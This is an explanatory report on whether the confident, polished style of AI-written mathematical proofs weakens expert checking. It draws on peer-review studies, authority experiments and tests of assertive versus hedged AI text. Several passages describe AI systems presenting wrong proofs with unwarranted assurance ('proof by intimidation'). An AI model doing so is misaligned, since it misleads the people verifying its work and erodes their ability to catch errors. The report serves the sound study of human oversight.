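# Confident tone and the checking of AI-generated mathematical proofs

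## What the worry is and how it can be tested

For most of history, people wrote mathematical proofs and other people checked them. AI systems now write proofs too, and some of these settle famous questions. Fukui recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) that a mechanical check in November 2026 took about a day to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with Anthropic's model Claude. AI systems also write wrong proofs, in the same assured style as the right ones, and several mathematicians have warned that this style could lead experts to accept errors. Their claim is about how experts read proofs, so measuring how often a model is wrong would not be enough to test it.

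### The Berkeley meeting

The best-known form of the warning dates from Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, a retreat for mathematicians held in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI models, wanted to finish the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problem set. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, thirty mathematicians split into groups of six and tried to devise problems that they could solve but o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, could not. Each problem the model failed to solve earned its inventor $7,500. They ended up with ten such problems.

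Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped to lead and judge the meeting, gave o4-mini a question that specialists would recognise as open and that was about hard enough for a doctoral thesis. He watched for ten minutes as it went through the literature, tried a simplified version of the problem, and produced an answer. It added that no citation was necessary because it had computed the mystery number itself. Yang-Hui He, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, described the unease this way: "I think o4-mini has mastered proof by intimidation".

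In an old joke among mathematicians, an author who cannot or will not supply a step writes "clearly" or "it is trivial that" and counts on the reader being too embarrassed to ask.

The answer that startled Ono was correct, however. Ono and Yang-Hui He were well placed to worry that people would trust the model too much, but the published account of the weekend doesn't describe anyone accepting a wrong answer. That was unlikely to happen, since participants were supposed to bring problems whose solutions they knew.

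### How mathematicians check a proof

The fear makes more sense given how little of a proof an expert normally verifies. Before publishing a mathematics paper, a journal's editor usually sends it to just one referee, an expert who checks it. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected about a hundred technical reports by referees. The interviewees said that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though fifty was not unusual for some.

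Many interviewees began by saying that they would not read line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument and spend their time on the steps they could not have supplied themselves. They give plausible passages much less attention. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because anybody who had thought about the problem knew that the difficulty had to be there. Another had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second part.

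Lack of time is only part of the reason referees don't check every step. Authors deliberately leave out routine steps because a proof with every step written down would be too long for anyone to take in. A referee who went through it line by line could also lose sight of whether the whole argument holds together. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) describes spending weeks refereeing a 104-page paper that built on several hundred pages of other recent work, without feeling the need to check every detail. An expert recognises the standard parts and concentrates on where the argument departs from earlier work. A non-expert would have to check everything and would probably still miss some common mistakes, such as when an author quotes a theorem word for word but overlooks an assumption stated many pages earlier in its source.

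According to the editors, referees seldom find an outright fatal mistake. They find gaps, which one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees called "a spot where a miracle happens". A gap can be harmless or fatal to the paper. Nick Katz followed Andrew Wiles's lectures on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without noticing its flaw. He found it later, as a referee, while emailing Wiles questions about the written version. Catching an error therefore depends a great deal on where the reader decides to slow down, and the reader has to decide that before verifying much of the proof.

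### The smell test

In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) call what guides this decision a "smell", meaning an expert's first impression of whether an argument is sound, formed from its surface before checking the steps. A bad smell comes from warning signs that a reader can notice well before finding any particular error. An argument smells good partly because the text seems to explain *why* the result holds, including which steps matter most, which are new, and which are routine. If the argument has a clear strategy, a mistake such as a misplaced sign is also more likely to be fixable without abandoning that strategy.

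According to Klowden and Tao, the smell test worked reasonably well because mathematicians with good intuition mostly wrote convincing proofs that were largely correct, while proofs by those without it had enough visible faults to arouse suspicion. Referees have relied on the test more and more as papers in some fields have grown past a hundred pages.

Tao told Live Science, for *'Proof by intimidation'*, that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. Klowden and Tao say this is because developers build models to produce text as close as possible to correct human proofs. The writing can be nearly flawless even when the argument depends on a blunder, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime.

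Evenly polished writing deprives referees of an overall impression and also of cues about where to check most carefully. Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a proof can be "too slickly written", so that the hard steps read as smoothly as the easy ones. Human authors tend to leave traces where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, and readers can use these to decide where to slow down. Referees do use such cues. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described noticing that a write-up had suddenly turned "a little lackadaisical", with a different level of detail, and wanting to check every word from that point.

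Even before AI, good writing was never a very reliable sign that a proof was correct. Granville remarks that most papers with important mistakes are coherently written. Good writing probably helped readers tell professionals from cranks much better than it helped them tell a professional's sound papers from that same professional's flawed ones.

Some data from outside the refereeing of proofs point the same way as Tao's claim. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined preprints from many fields up to June 2024. Complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers written without AI help, but with a lower chance among papers whose abstracts showed statistical signs of AI use. They found the same reversal in the referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.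 The study does not establish cause, and complex writing is not the same as a confident tone. Quality was also measured by the reviewers' own verdicts, so if the more complex AI-assisted papers got worse marks, the reviewers were not, on the whole, fooled by the prose.

### What a broken signal does to a reader's beliefs

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes Tao's claim precise. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 100 proofs arrive on an editor's desk and 20 of them are right, so that the prior probability of a proof being right is 0.2. Suppose too that 80% of the right proofs, and only 20% of the wrong ones, show polished confidence. Then 16 right proofs and 16 wrong ones have it, and the probability that a polished proof is right comes to

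(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

Knowing only that a proof is polished raises the probability that it is right from 0.2 to 0.5. Only 4 of the 68 unpolished proofs, about 6%, are right. An editor who sends only the polished proofs for careful checking needs 32 papers read instead of 100, and still finds 16 of the 20 right ones.

Now suppose every proof is written with polished confidence, whether it is right or wrong. The calculation becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), so the probability that a confident proof is right stays at 0.2. An editor who has noticed the change only has more work, with 100 papers to send out instead of 32. An editor who keeps using the old rule gives each paper a 50% chance of being right when the actual chance is 20%.

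Without style as a guide, reviewers have only their prior estimate of whether a proof is correct, and they sometimes act on that alone. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper in 2026 claiming that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. Without looking for an error, the reviewer replied that claimed proofs of this statement almost always contain a subtle mistake and that this one was very unlikely to be an exception. The reviewer advised Fukui to rewrite the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The rewrite exposed a gap, but a reviewer following the same policy would have turned away a correct proof by a stranger just as quickly.

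This all concerns what a reader should believe *before* checking. An expert who checks properly can start from a mistaken estimate of 0.5 and still find the error. The warning about experts is the stronger claim that a confident tone also affects the checking.

### Four things that are easily confused

"Polished confidence" was convenient for the arithmetic, but it runs together several things that a test has to keep apart.

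Assertive tone is wording that presents claims as certain, whatever the grounds for them. "Clearly the series converges uniformly" is assertive. "The series probably converges uniformly, but I have not checked the endpoints" contains two hedges, which are words or phrases that mark a claim as uncertain. The mathematical step, including any error, is the same in both. In an experiment, a hedge placed exactly on the faulty step softens the tone but also shows readers where to look. If they then catch more errors, the reason may be the hedge's position rather than the softer tone.

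The author's reputation is a separate matter from tone, although the joke about intimidation usually has a famous author in it. Referees in mathematics normally know who wrote the paper, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees agreed that they read more or less carefully depending on the name. Their trust covers only the subjects in which the author has a record, and some authors are known to be sloppy. Trust can also let serious errors through. Vladimir Voevodsky discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was false, and concluded, in Fukui's account, that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

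An author's reputation even changes what assertive words such as "obvious" mean. Greiffenhagen quotes a remark by the mathematician Boas to the effect that if Bohnenblust calls something obvious, it is, but if von Neumann does, a genius can prove it in three months. Readers who know the author can interpret the word accordingly, but it is much less clear how they should interpret it when a model uses it.

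A proof can also be polished and complete in form, with clean notation, tidy lemmas and no visible omissions. It can have this polish without a confident tone, or the reverse. Yang-Hui He's remark at Berkeley was about tone, while most of what Tao describes is polish. If Tao is right that the problem is uniform polish, teaching models to write "probably" more often might not help much.

Finally, some errors are hard to find however the proof is worded. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* quotes Tao as saying that the errors in AI proofs are often "really subtle" and, once spotted, "really stupid", of a kind no human would have made. Experts who go straight to the parts of a paper where people tend to go wrong may miss such errors, however modestly the model phrased them. A missed error in a confident AI proof is therefore weak evidence about the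 effect of confidence, unless it is also known how often mathematicians miss the same error in a cautious version. People can also defer to a machine without being swayed by its tone, since automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, can occur even when the output is only a number on a screen.

### Missing more errors, in two different ways

If researchers isolate tone and find that checkers accept more wrong proofs when the wording is assertive, the increase could have two different causes. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, can be used to distinguish them.

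The theory needs two rates. One is the share of wrong proofs that checkers flag (the hit rate, H), and the other is the share of right proofs that they flag by mistake (the false-alarm rate, FA). From these come two quantities, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines in the usual way:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA)),

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a checker tells wrong proofs from right ones, whatever the checker's general readiness to object. The response criterion, c, reflects how much doubt a checker needs before objecting, and a higher value means more reluctance. Here are three invented results:

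| Wording of the proofs | Wrong proofs flagged | Right proofs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Assertive, outcome A | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Assertive, outcome B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

In both assertive outcomes the checkers let 40% of the wrong proofs through, twice as many as before. In outcome A they also raise fewer unfounded objections, and d′ hardly moves. They can tell good proofs from bad as well as they ever could, but they need more doubt before they will say anything. In outcome B they object to right proofs as often as before and have simply become worse at spotting the wrong ones. (The value of c rises in outcome B as well, because the formula measures it from the midpoint between right and wrong proofs, and the midpoint has moved. The unchanged 10% shows that the checkers demand no more doubt than they did.)

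Only outcome B would count as tone overriding scrutiny, because the reader checks the proof less well, perhaps by skipping a step marked "clearly" or not slowing down in the right place. Outcome A is closer to intimidation in the everyday sense, since the reader has a doubt but keeps quiet about it. The damage to a journal is nearly the same. If 80 out of 100 submissions are wrong, 62% of the papers it accepts will be wrong under outcome A and 64% under outcome B, compared with 47% with cautious wording. An editor might reverse outcome A just by instructing referees to report every step they could not follow, whereas outcome B calls for more time, a different way of writing proofs, or a mechanical check.

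A shift of criterion is not always a mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people deciding whether to accept an AI's advice. Leaning towards acceptance improves the results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate. A mathematician may be sensible to object less often because a model has a good record, but not because the model wrote "clearly", if it writes that whether or not the step is correct.

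An experiment therefore has to include both correct and incorrect proofs, and to count unfounded objections. If it scores only the errors caught, it cannot distinguish outcome A from outcome B, and a referee who rejected every proof would get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests of how well people work with AI, and uses signal detection to score the checking tasks.

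In an ideal test for mathematics, researchers would take a set of AI proofs, some sound and some with a known error, and write each in an assertive and a cautious version with the same steps and layout and no author's name. They would place the hedges without regard to where the errors are. They would then give each mathematician one version of each proof, chosen at random, and record every objection. The test would have to be fairly large, because with 30 judgements of correct proofs in each condition, the difference between 10% and 3% is three objections against one. No such experiment appears to have been published. The closest ones with mathematicians as readers varied the name at the top of the argument and kept the wording the same.

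## Mathematicians rating arguments with and without a famous author's name

Mathematicians often say that whether a proof is right doesn't depend on who wrote it. Scholars of mathematical practice disagreed about whether readers judge proofs that way. Hanna argued in 1983 that an author's reputation does more than rigorous proof to get a theorem accepted. Twenty years later, Selden and Selden wrote that mathematicians seem to treat a proof as independent of its author. Neither side had experimental evidence. *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, 2009) reported three experiments on the question.

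### The three experiments

The first experiment included 190 research mathematicians at Australian and British universities and 194 undergraduates at three highly ranked British universities. Each participant read three short arguments on a website and used a slider from 0% to 100% to rate how persuaded they were. For each argument, participants were randomly assigned to see either a page that named its source or an otherwise identical page that did not.

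One argument was heuristic, meaning that it made a claim plausible without proving it. It came from a talk by the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and supported the conjecture that a million sevens in a row occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. The digits of π seem to behave like random ones, and any given string should eventually turn up in an endless random sequence.

Another argument was a picture that J. E. Littlewood, a celebrated analyst, had used as a proof. The theorem states that when a continuous increasing function is applied repeatedly, every starting point either stays where it is or converges to a point that does. His whole text was "The only proof needed is", followed by the diagram.

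The last was a complete proof, from an undergraduate textbook, that the *n*-th prime number is at most 2^(2^(*n*−1)). Some prime must divide the product of the first *k* primes plus 1, but none of the first *k* can, because each leaves a remainder of 1. So the next prime is no bigger than this number, and the bounds on the earlier primes keep the number within the required limit. A mathematician can check this in a minute or two.

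Gowers's name raised the ratings of his argument by about 8 points across the two groups, and by 10 among the researchers. Littlewood's name raised the researchers' ratings of the picture by 17 points but didn't raise the students', whose average was 40.8 without the name and 34.3 with it, a drop small enough to be chance. The comments suggest that the groups differed because students were more likely to object that a picture is not a proof. Thirteen of the 36 students who commented on the picture made that objection, and one called proving things with a graph "a cardinal sin". Only 2 of the 35 researchers who commented objected in this way, while 12 discussed how close the picture came to a proof. For the textbook proof, naming the source made no significant difference to either group.

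Perhaps the textbook did not have much authority, or the proof was too easy. The second experiment, with 71 mathematicians at American universities, therefore used a harder proof by George Pólya, about the area under the graph of a polynomial, in place of the textbook proof. Pólya was about as eminent as Littlewood, but his proof got an average rating of 78.7 both with and without his name. The results for the other two arguments were much the same as before.

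The third experiment addressed an ambiguity in the question. One participant had given Gowers's argument 2% because a journal ought to reject anything so unrigorous, while another had given it 80% because it would be surprising if the claim were false. A famous name might have changed how people interpreted the question without changing what they believed. So Inglis and Mejía-Ramos asked 214 more mathematicians how persuaded they were that the claim was true, given "only the information" in the argument. Gowers's and Littlewood's names still added more than 11 points each, even though the new instruction gave participants a good reason to ignore them.

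These are the average ratings by research mathematicians in all three experiments:

| Argument | Experiment | Source not named | Source named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers's heuristic argument | 1 | 35.8 | 45.9 | +10.1 |
| | 2 | 27.8 | 40.0 | +12.2 |
| | 3 | 24.2 | 35.8 | +11.6 |
| Littlewood's picture | 1 | 36.1 | 53.4 | +17.3 |
| | 2 | 39.8 | 63.5 | +23.7 |
| | 3 | 36.2 | 47.6 | +11.4 |
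| Textbook proof | 1 | 82.2 | 80.3 | −1.9 |
| | 3 | 90.4 | 83.9 | −6.5 |
| Pólya's proof | 2 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 0.0 |

The effect of a name on the two informal arguments seems reliable, since it appeared in three separate samples, but its relevance to checking is less clear. *How persuaded are you?* (2008), by the same two researchers, lists five things that people may be rating when they answer such a question: how far they trust the evidence, how likely the conclusion is, how well the evidence supports the conclusion, whether the author has claimed too much, and whether the argument would be acceptable in some setting such as a journal. The list does not include looking for a mistake. None of the arguments contained a planted error, so the experiments could not measure how often people found errors or whether a famous name made them worse at it.

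The ratings also don't directly measure the effect of tone, because the wording stayed the same when the name was removed. Adding the name raised the ratings of both Littlewood's argument, which is worded very assertively, and Gowers's, which ends by admitting that it is "not a proof".

### Doubt that remains after reading

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos explain the pattern with a simple model. A reader first works through the argument, and the author's name can affect the judgement only if the reader is still unsure whether the argument is sound. The textbook proof left almost nobody unsure. Many students were also sure about the picture, since they had learned that pictures don't count as proofs. The researchers had a more flexible attitude to pictures and were less sure, so Littlewood's name could influence them more.

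One participant wrote that a name would help because a reputable mathematician would presumably tell us about any convincing arguments to the contrary. That inference is reasonable, but it requires the author to be likely to know of such arguments and honest enough to mention them.

The model may also help explain differences between fields. Earlier studies of peer review found that authors' names and affiliations influenced reviewers in economics and psychology but not in medicine, where reviewers have stricter guidelines for judging a paper. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos tentatively suggest that economists and psychologists are left with more doubt. Marginal Revolution's *Ideological bias and argument from authority among economists* (2019) describes a later experiment by Javdani and Chang that fits this. Economists in 19 countries agreed less with the same statements when the researchers removed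 a mainstream source or replaced it with a less mainstream one.

For AI proofs, the most important question is why the author's name had no effect on ratings of the two formal proofs. Mathematicians may ignore the author once an argument has the form of a proof. Or these proofs may have been so short that readers could settle every doubt themselves. In that case, the result would not carry over to a hundred-page proof by an AI, because few readers will finish it without some doubts left. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos leave the question open, but their model favours the second explanation. It implies that names should matter more when a proof is very hard or the reader has little time.

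The ratings of Pólya's proof are too imprecise to distinguish between the two. If doubt is crudely measured as 100 minus the rating, Gowers's name reduced readers' doubt by 16%, 17% and 15% in the three experiments. Pólya's proof scored 78.7 without his name, which leaves 21.3 points of doubt. If a name removes a fixed share of doubt, an assumption that goes beyond the paper, a 16% reduction would raise the proof's rating by 3.4 points. But only 60 mathematicians rated the proof, and their ratings varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the name extends about 16 points either way. Detecting a 3.4-point effect reliably would have required roughly 1,200 mathematicians in each group.

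Littlewood's name removed a larger share, between 18% and 39%, but even 39% would have added only about 8 points to Pólya's rating. So one would expect the null result whether or not formal proofs were immune. The textbook proof is better evidence for immunity, since its ratings were slightly lower both times when the source was named, but a textbook doesn't have Littlewood's prestige.

### How mathematicians deal with doubtful steps

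If an author's name matters only when doubt remains, its influence depends on how much doubt mathematicians have when they finish checking a formal proof. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) observed eight mathematicians as each checked six to eight purported proofs. On 77 occasions, they were unsure about a statement. In 15 of those cases they wrote a small proof to settle it. In 33 they relied on an informal argument that left out significant details, and in 19 they tried the statement on examples, usually only a few and sometimes just one.

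Examples can be a poor guide to whether a statement is true. The statement that 1141*n*² + 1 is never a perfect square holds for every positive whole number *n* up to about 10²⁵, but it is false. Mathematicians know this and choose their examples with care. But Weber, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2014), in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, report a survey in which 43% of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience agreed that they quite often check a doubtful statement with examples, assume it is correct and read on, while 28% disagreed. A referee who has passed a long proof may therefore have accepted many of its steps with high confidence rather than certainty.

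Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said that the author would influence how they read a proof. "There's something about trusting the source," one said. This person would assume that the steps in a proof by a mathematician friend were right and work hard to justify each one, but would be less inclined to work through something odd in a student's proof.

So trust can make people careless, but it can also make them work harder to find a reason why the step is true. If the step is false, that work might expose the error, or the reader might come up with a bad reason and accept it. The interviews don't show how often each happens.

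Surveys suggest that many mathematicians also take formal proofs on trust. In one survey that Weber and colleagues describe, 72% of the 118 respondents agreed that they quite often believe a proof is correct because it is in an academic journal. 83% said that when they read a proof in a respected journal, they are often very confident that it is correct because they trust the author. Mathematicians evidently rely less on the author's name when checking is their job, though many still do. Among the 54 respondents with refereeing experience, 39% said that trust in the author often makes them very confident in a manuscript they are refereeing, and 41% said that it does not.

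This is hard to reconcile with the idea that formal proofs are immune. The surveys have their own weakness, since they rely on mathematicians' self-reports. Confidence in a trusted author's proof is usually, but not always, justified. Greiffenhagen mentions a 1935 catalogue of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians.

Individual mathematicians differ a great deal in how readily they accept a result on other people's authority. Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*. One said she would be "psychologically disabled" from using a result whose proof she could not follow, however much she respected the people who believed it. Another assumed that anything in a journal was correct.

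Evidence about how an author's name affects the reception of very long proofs comes mostly from famous cases, and it is mixed. When Grigori Perelman announced his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, one mathematician said that it "must be right", partly because Perelman's earlier work had been reliable. Because of Shinichi Mochizuki's reputation, mathematicians did not dismiss his very strange manuscript on the abc conjecture as the work of a crank, but months later they still had not verified it. Apparently, mathematicians may read a proof because of its author's name without accepting it, at least when the theorem is famous enough to attract many readers. An ordinary long paper does not attract as many, so its referee has more reason to rely on the author's name.

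### Disagreement over what counts as an error

Mathematicians don't always agree on whether a proof is valid, which leaves even more room for doubt. Selden and Selden had discussed two short arguments in elementary number theory, and considered one plainly valid and the other invalid because of a gap. Across two later studies, 20 mathematicians judged both arguments. Only 14 accepted the valid one, and 12 rejected the one with the gap. If the Seldens were right about both, these readers had a hit rate of 60% for detecting an invalid argument, a false-alarm rate of 30% and a d′ of about 0.8, which is very poor for experts reading a few lines of easy mathematics.

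Carelessness is probably not the only reason mathematicians disagree about whether an argument is valid. In a larger study, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock showed 109 mathematicians an argument for the standard formula for the integral of 1/*x*. The argument swapped a limit and an integral without justification, which works in this case but not in general. Twenty-nine of the mathematicians called the argument valid. When the researchers then pointed out the unjustified swap, most people on both sides thought the criticism reasonable, but 24 of the 29 said it did not make the argument invalid. They had a different view of how much an author may leave out. Half of the applied mathematicians had accepted the argument, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians.

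Mathematicians seem to agree much more when a proof contains nothing unusual. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they knew that colleagues might see these differently.

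An experiment on missed errors needs mistakes that nearly everyone would accept as mistakes once they saw them, such as a false lemma. With gaps, it would be hard to tell whether readers had missed an error because of the famous name or had trusted the author to fill the gap. That trust is often sensible, since a mathematician like Littlewood can probably supply a step he skips.

### Later studies of names on formal proofs

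The nearest follow-up with formal proofs is by Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*. They showed nine mathematicians three short proofs with some details left out, and said that a colleague had presented them in a lecture. They then showed the same proofs as a student's work. Most of the mathematicians accepted the colleague's version and were more critical of the student's. One said she would start by assuming that a colleague's proof was correct.

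That result is weak evidence that authorship affects how people judge formal proofs. The colleague's version always came first, so everyone judged the student's version on a second reading. A teacher may also mark a student down for leaving something out without doubting that the proof works, since part of the job is to see whether the student understands it.

Inglis and Aberdein (2020), in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, ran a randomised experiment on a different question, whether a proof's source affects how beautiful mathematicians find it. They gave 203 mathematicians a short proof of a theorem in geometry, and told half of them that it came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a well-known collection of beautiful proofs. They analysed the responses of 194. Pure mathematicians who were told the source rated the proof as more beautiful than those who were not, at 12.7 against 10.6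 on a scale from 4 to 20. Applied mathematicians did not, perhaps because fewer of them knew what the title refers to.

The source had no significant effect on ratings of precision, which combined words such as "careful" and "rigorous". So the name of a source can change how mathematicians judge a formal proof without making the proof look more rigorous. This mildly supports immunity. But the proof was only a paragraph long, and readers may not take a book's fame for elegance as a sign of rigour.

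### An AI as the named author

No experiment seems to have tested whether research mathematicians judge a proof differently when they are told that an AI wrote it. In *An analysis of AI generated proof and student proof validation*, a talk at a student research conference, Olson and Schwartz (2025) described a survey on whether knowing that ChatGPT wrote an argument affects how valid students think it is. Their published summary gives no results.

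Work outside mathematics suggests that an AI label can affect people's effort as well as their beliefs. Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 people a tutorial in creative coding. All the feedback came from the same language model, but some participants believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from a human teaching assistant. Those who believed a human was involved put more effort into their own work. An AI label might similarly reduce the effort referees put into checking, even if it also made them more suspicious. This is only a guess, because the participants were learners working on their own code.

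A mathematician can also infer less from a model's name than from Littlewood's. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 research papers a day. Mathematicians learn over time which human authors are reliable, but these papers would all have the same author, so the name could not help anyone separate the good ones from the bad. The name might still be some evidence of quality, since a model with a good overall record deserves more trust than one without. But the participant's inference about Gowers would be shaky if applied to a model, because it depends on the author mentioning known problems.

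The authority effect could also reach AI proofs when a well-known mathematician puts their name to one. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which a journal asked one of the essay's authors for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician. As he read it, he came to suspect that an AI had written all of it. The mathematician may well have checked the paper line by line. If not, readers who read it less carefully because of the name are relying on a check that never took place.

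Long AI proofs are also likely to leave readers with the kind of doubt that lets an author's name influence their judgment. According to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), some mathematicians complain that AI proofs are hard to interpret and dwell on trivial details. Expert examination may not remove all the doubt. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main results it covered, but allowed for unresolved gaps and incomplete verification.

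### A caption under a picture

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos came closer to testing the effect of wording in a separate pair of experiments (*On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, 2009). This time they varied the text and named no author. The claim was Young's inequality, which says that the area of a certain rectangle is never more than the sum of two areas under curves. Everyone saw two diagrams as evidence. Half also saw a paragraph that the researchers had written to describe the diagrams without adding any deductive argument.

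Of the 28 research mathematicians who saw the paragraph, 19 said the evidence showed the claim to be "definitely true", compared with 9 of the 28 who saw only the diagrams. Among the students, 13 of the 34 who saw the paragraph said so, compared with 2 of the 24 who saw only the diagrams.

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos repeated the experiment with 24 mathematicians and 39 students to test whether the paragraph had only helped people to understand the diagrams. They added arrows to the version without text to point out the important features. The paragraph still made the evidence significantly more persuasive. The researchers concluded that readers worry less about relying on a picture when they also have the same information in words.

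Part of the effect may come from the paragraph's wording. It contains a "Therefore" and introduces the crucial inequality with "Notice that", so it looks like reasoning even though it only restates what the diagrams show. Research mathematicians can thus become surer of a claim because of text that gives them no new reason to believe it. But the experiment compared some text with none, not assertive text with cautious text. Young's inequality is also true, so the readers whom the paragraph convinced reached a correct conclusion.

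## Readers looking for errors in assertive and cautious AI answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, compared assertive and cautious text by asking people to find the mistakes in each. The readers were crowdworkers, members of the public who do short online tasks for pay, and the texts were everyday chatbot answers. It is still the early experiment closest to this report's question.

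### Hidden instructions to sound sure or unsure

Hosking and colleagues asked five language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions or explain how to do something. They added a hidden instruction to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" way, to use simpler language, or to use more complex language. A baseline version had no instruction about style. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in the 1,500 answers, another scored their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and how complex they were.

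An instruction about tone might change how many mistakes a model makes, so Hosking and colleagues also marked 300 of the examples themselves for each type of error, as a reference. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as containing an error, excluding answers in which the model refused to respond. A "misstatement" is an answer that misrepresents information in the request, such as a summary that changes what the article reported.

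| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstatements, crowdworkers | Misstatements, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors a little over half as often as the researchers did when the answers were cautious, but less than a tenth as often when they were assertive.

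Both crowdworker figures are low partly because of the conditions. The crowdworkers had to check two answers at a time for seven kinds of error, and the instructions asked them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence a pair, which came to more than £13 an hour for the median worker, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. Several people judged each answer and the most common verdict was used, so an error that only one of them noticed would usually count as missed.

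### What else the instructions changed

The instructions changed much more than tone, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tone on checking. For example, when asked for a sloe gin recipe, a model called Command 52B gave one under the assertive instruction. Under the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A reader looking for mistakes would have different claims to check in the two answers.

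The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, but this made the remaining cautious answers a selected group. Those answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual statements that could be wrong. That would explain why the researchers found factual errors in them about half as often as in the assertive answers, though the difference might also be due to chance. The percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones.

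The misstatements allow a fairer comparison because, by the researchers' count, they were about as common in the cautious answers as in the baseline ones. Crowdworkers marked 8.5% of the misstatements in the cautious answers and 5.0% of those in the baseline answers. So the gap doesn't come only from the cautious answers having fewer errors to find.

A more serious problem is that the table compares only totals, so it does not show whether the crowdworkers and the researchers marked the same answers. Crowdworkers could have produced the same figures for factual errors by marking 7% of the answers that sounded unsure and 2% of those that sounded sure, without checking any of them. In signal detection terms, the experiment cannot distinguish readers who became worse at finding errors from readers who became more reluctant to object.

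Crowdworkers may have marked answers down on general impression. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but did not make their facts less accurate. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early opinion of an answer, which then affects their other judgements. For the same reason, people could mark more errors in an answer that sounds unsure and unhelpful.

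Crowdworkers' ratings of assertiveness correlated strongly with their ratings of quality (0.68), but this may partly reflect the question's wording. The form labelled the assertiveness scale "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. A good answer is more persuasive than a bad one even when both have the same tone. This correlation is more relevant to how developers train models on human ratings than to whether readers catch errors.

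### Changing only the words

Two years later, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came much closer to varying tone alone. They took an AI's step-by-step reasoning towards a moral verdict on a pictured scene and swapped a few words. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral version used "likely" and "suggests", and the confident version used "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt". The researchers left some texts sound and, in others, removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. Each of 800 crowdworkers read one text and answered whether it contained a factual or logical error.

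Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. In Park and colleagues' statistical model, confident wording lowered the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Tone made no significant difference to how far readers agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

This is the best evidence so far that assertive wording reduces the number of objections when the argument is held constant. Park and colleagues call the effect a suppression of scrutiny, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Readers reported an error in 39% of the texts with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, an average of about 58%. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound texts. The reporting rates for the three tones average only 46%, so they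 almost certainly include the sound texts as well as the flawed ones.

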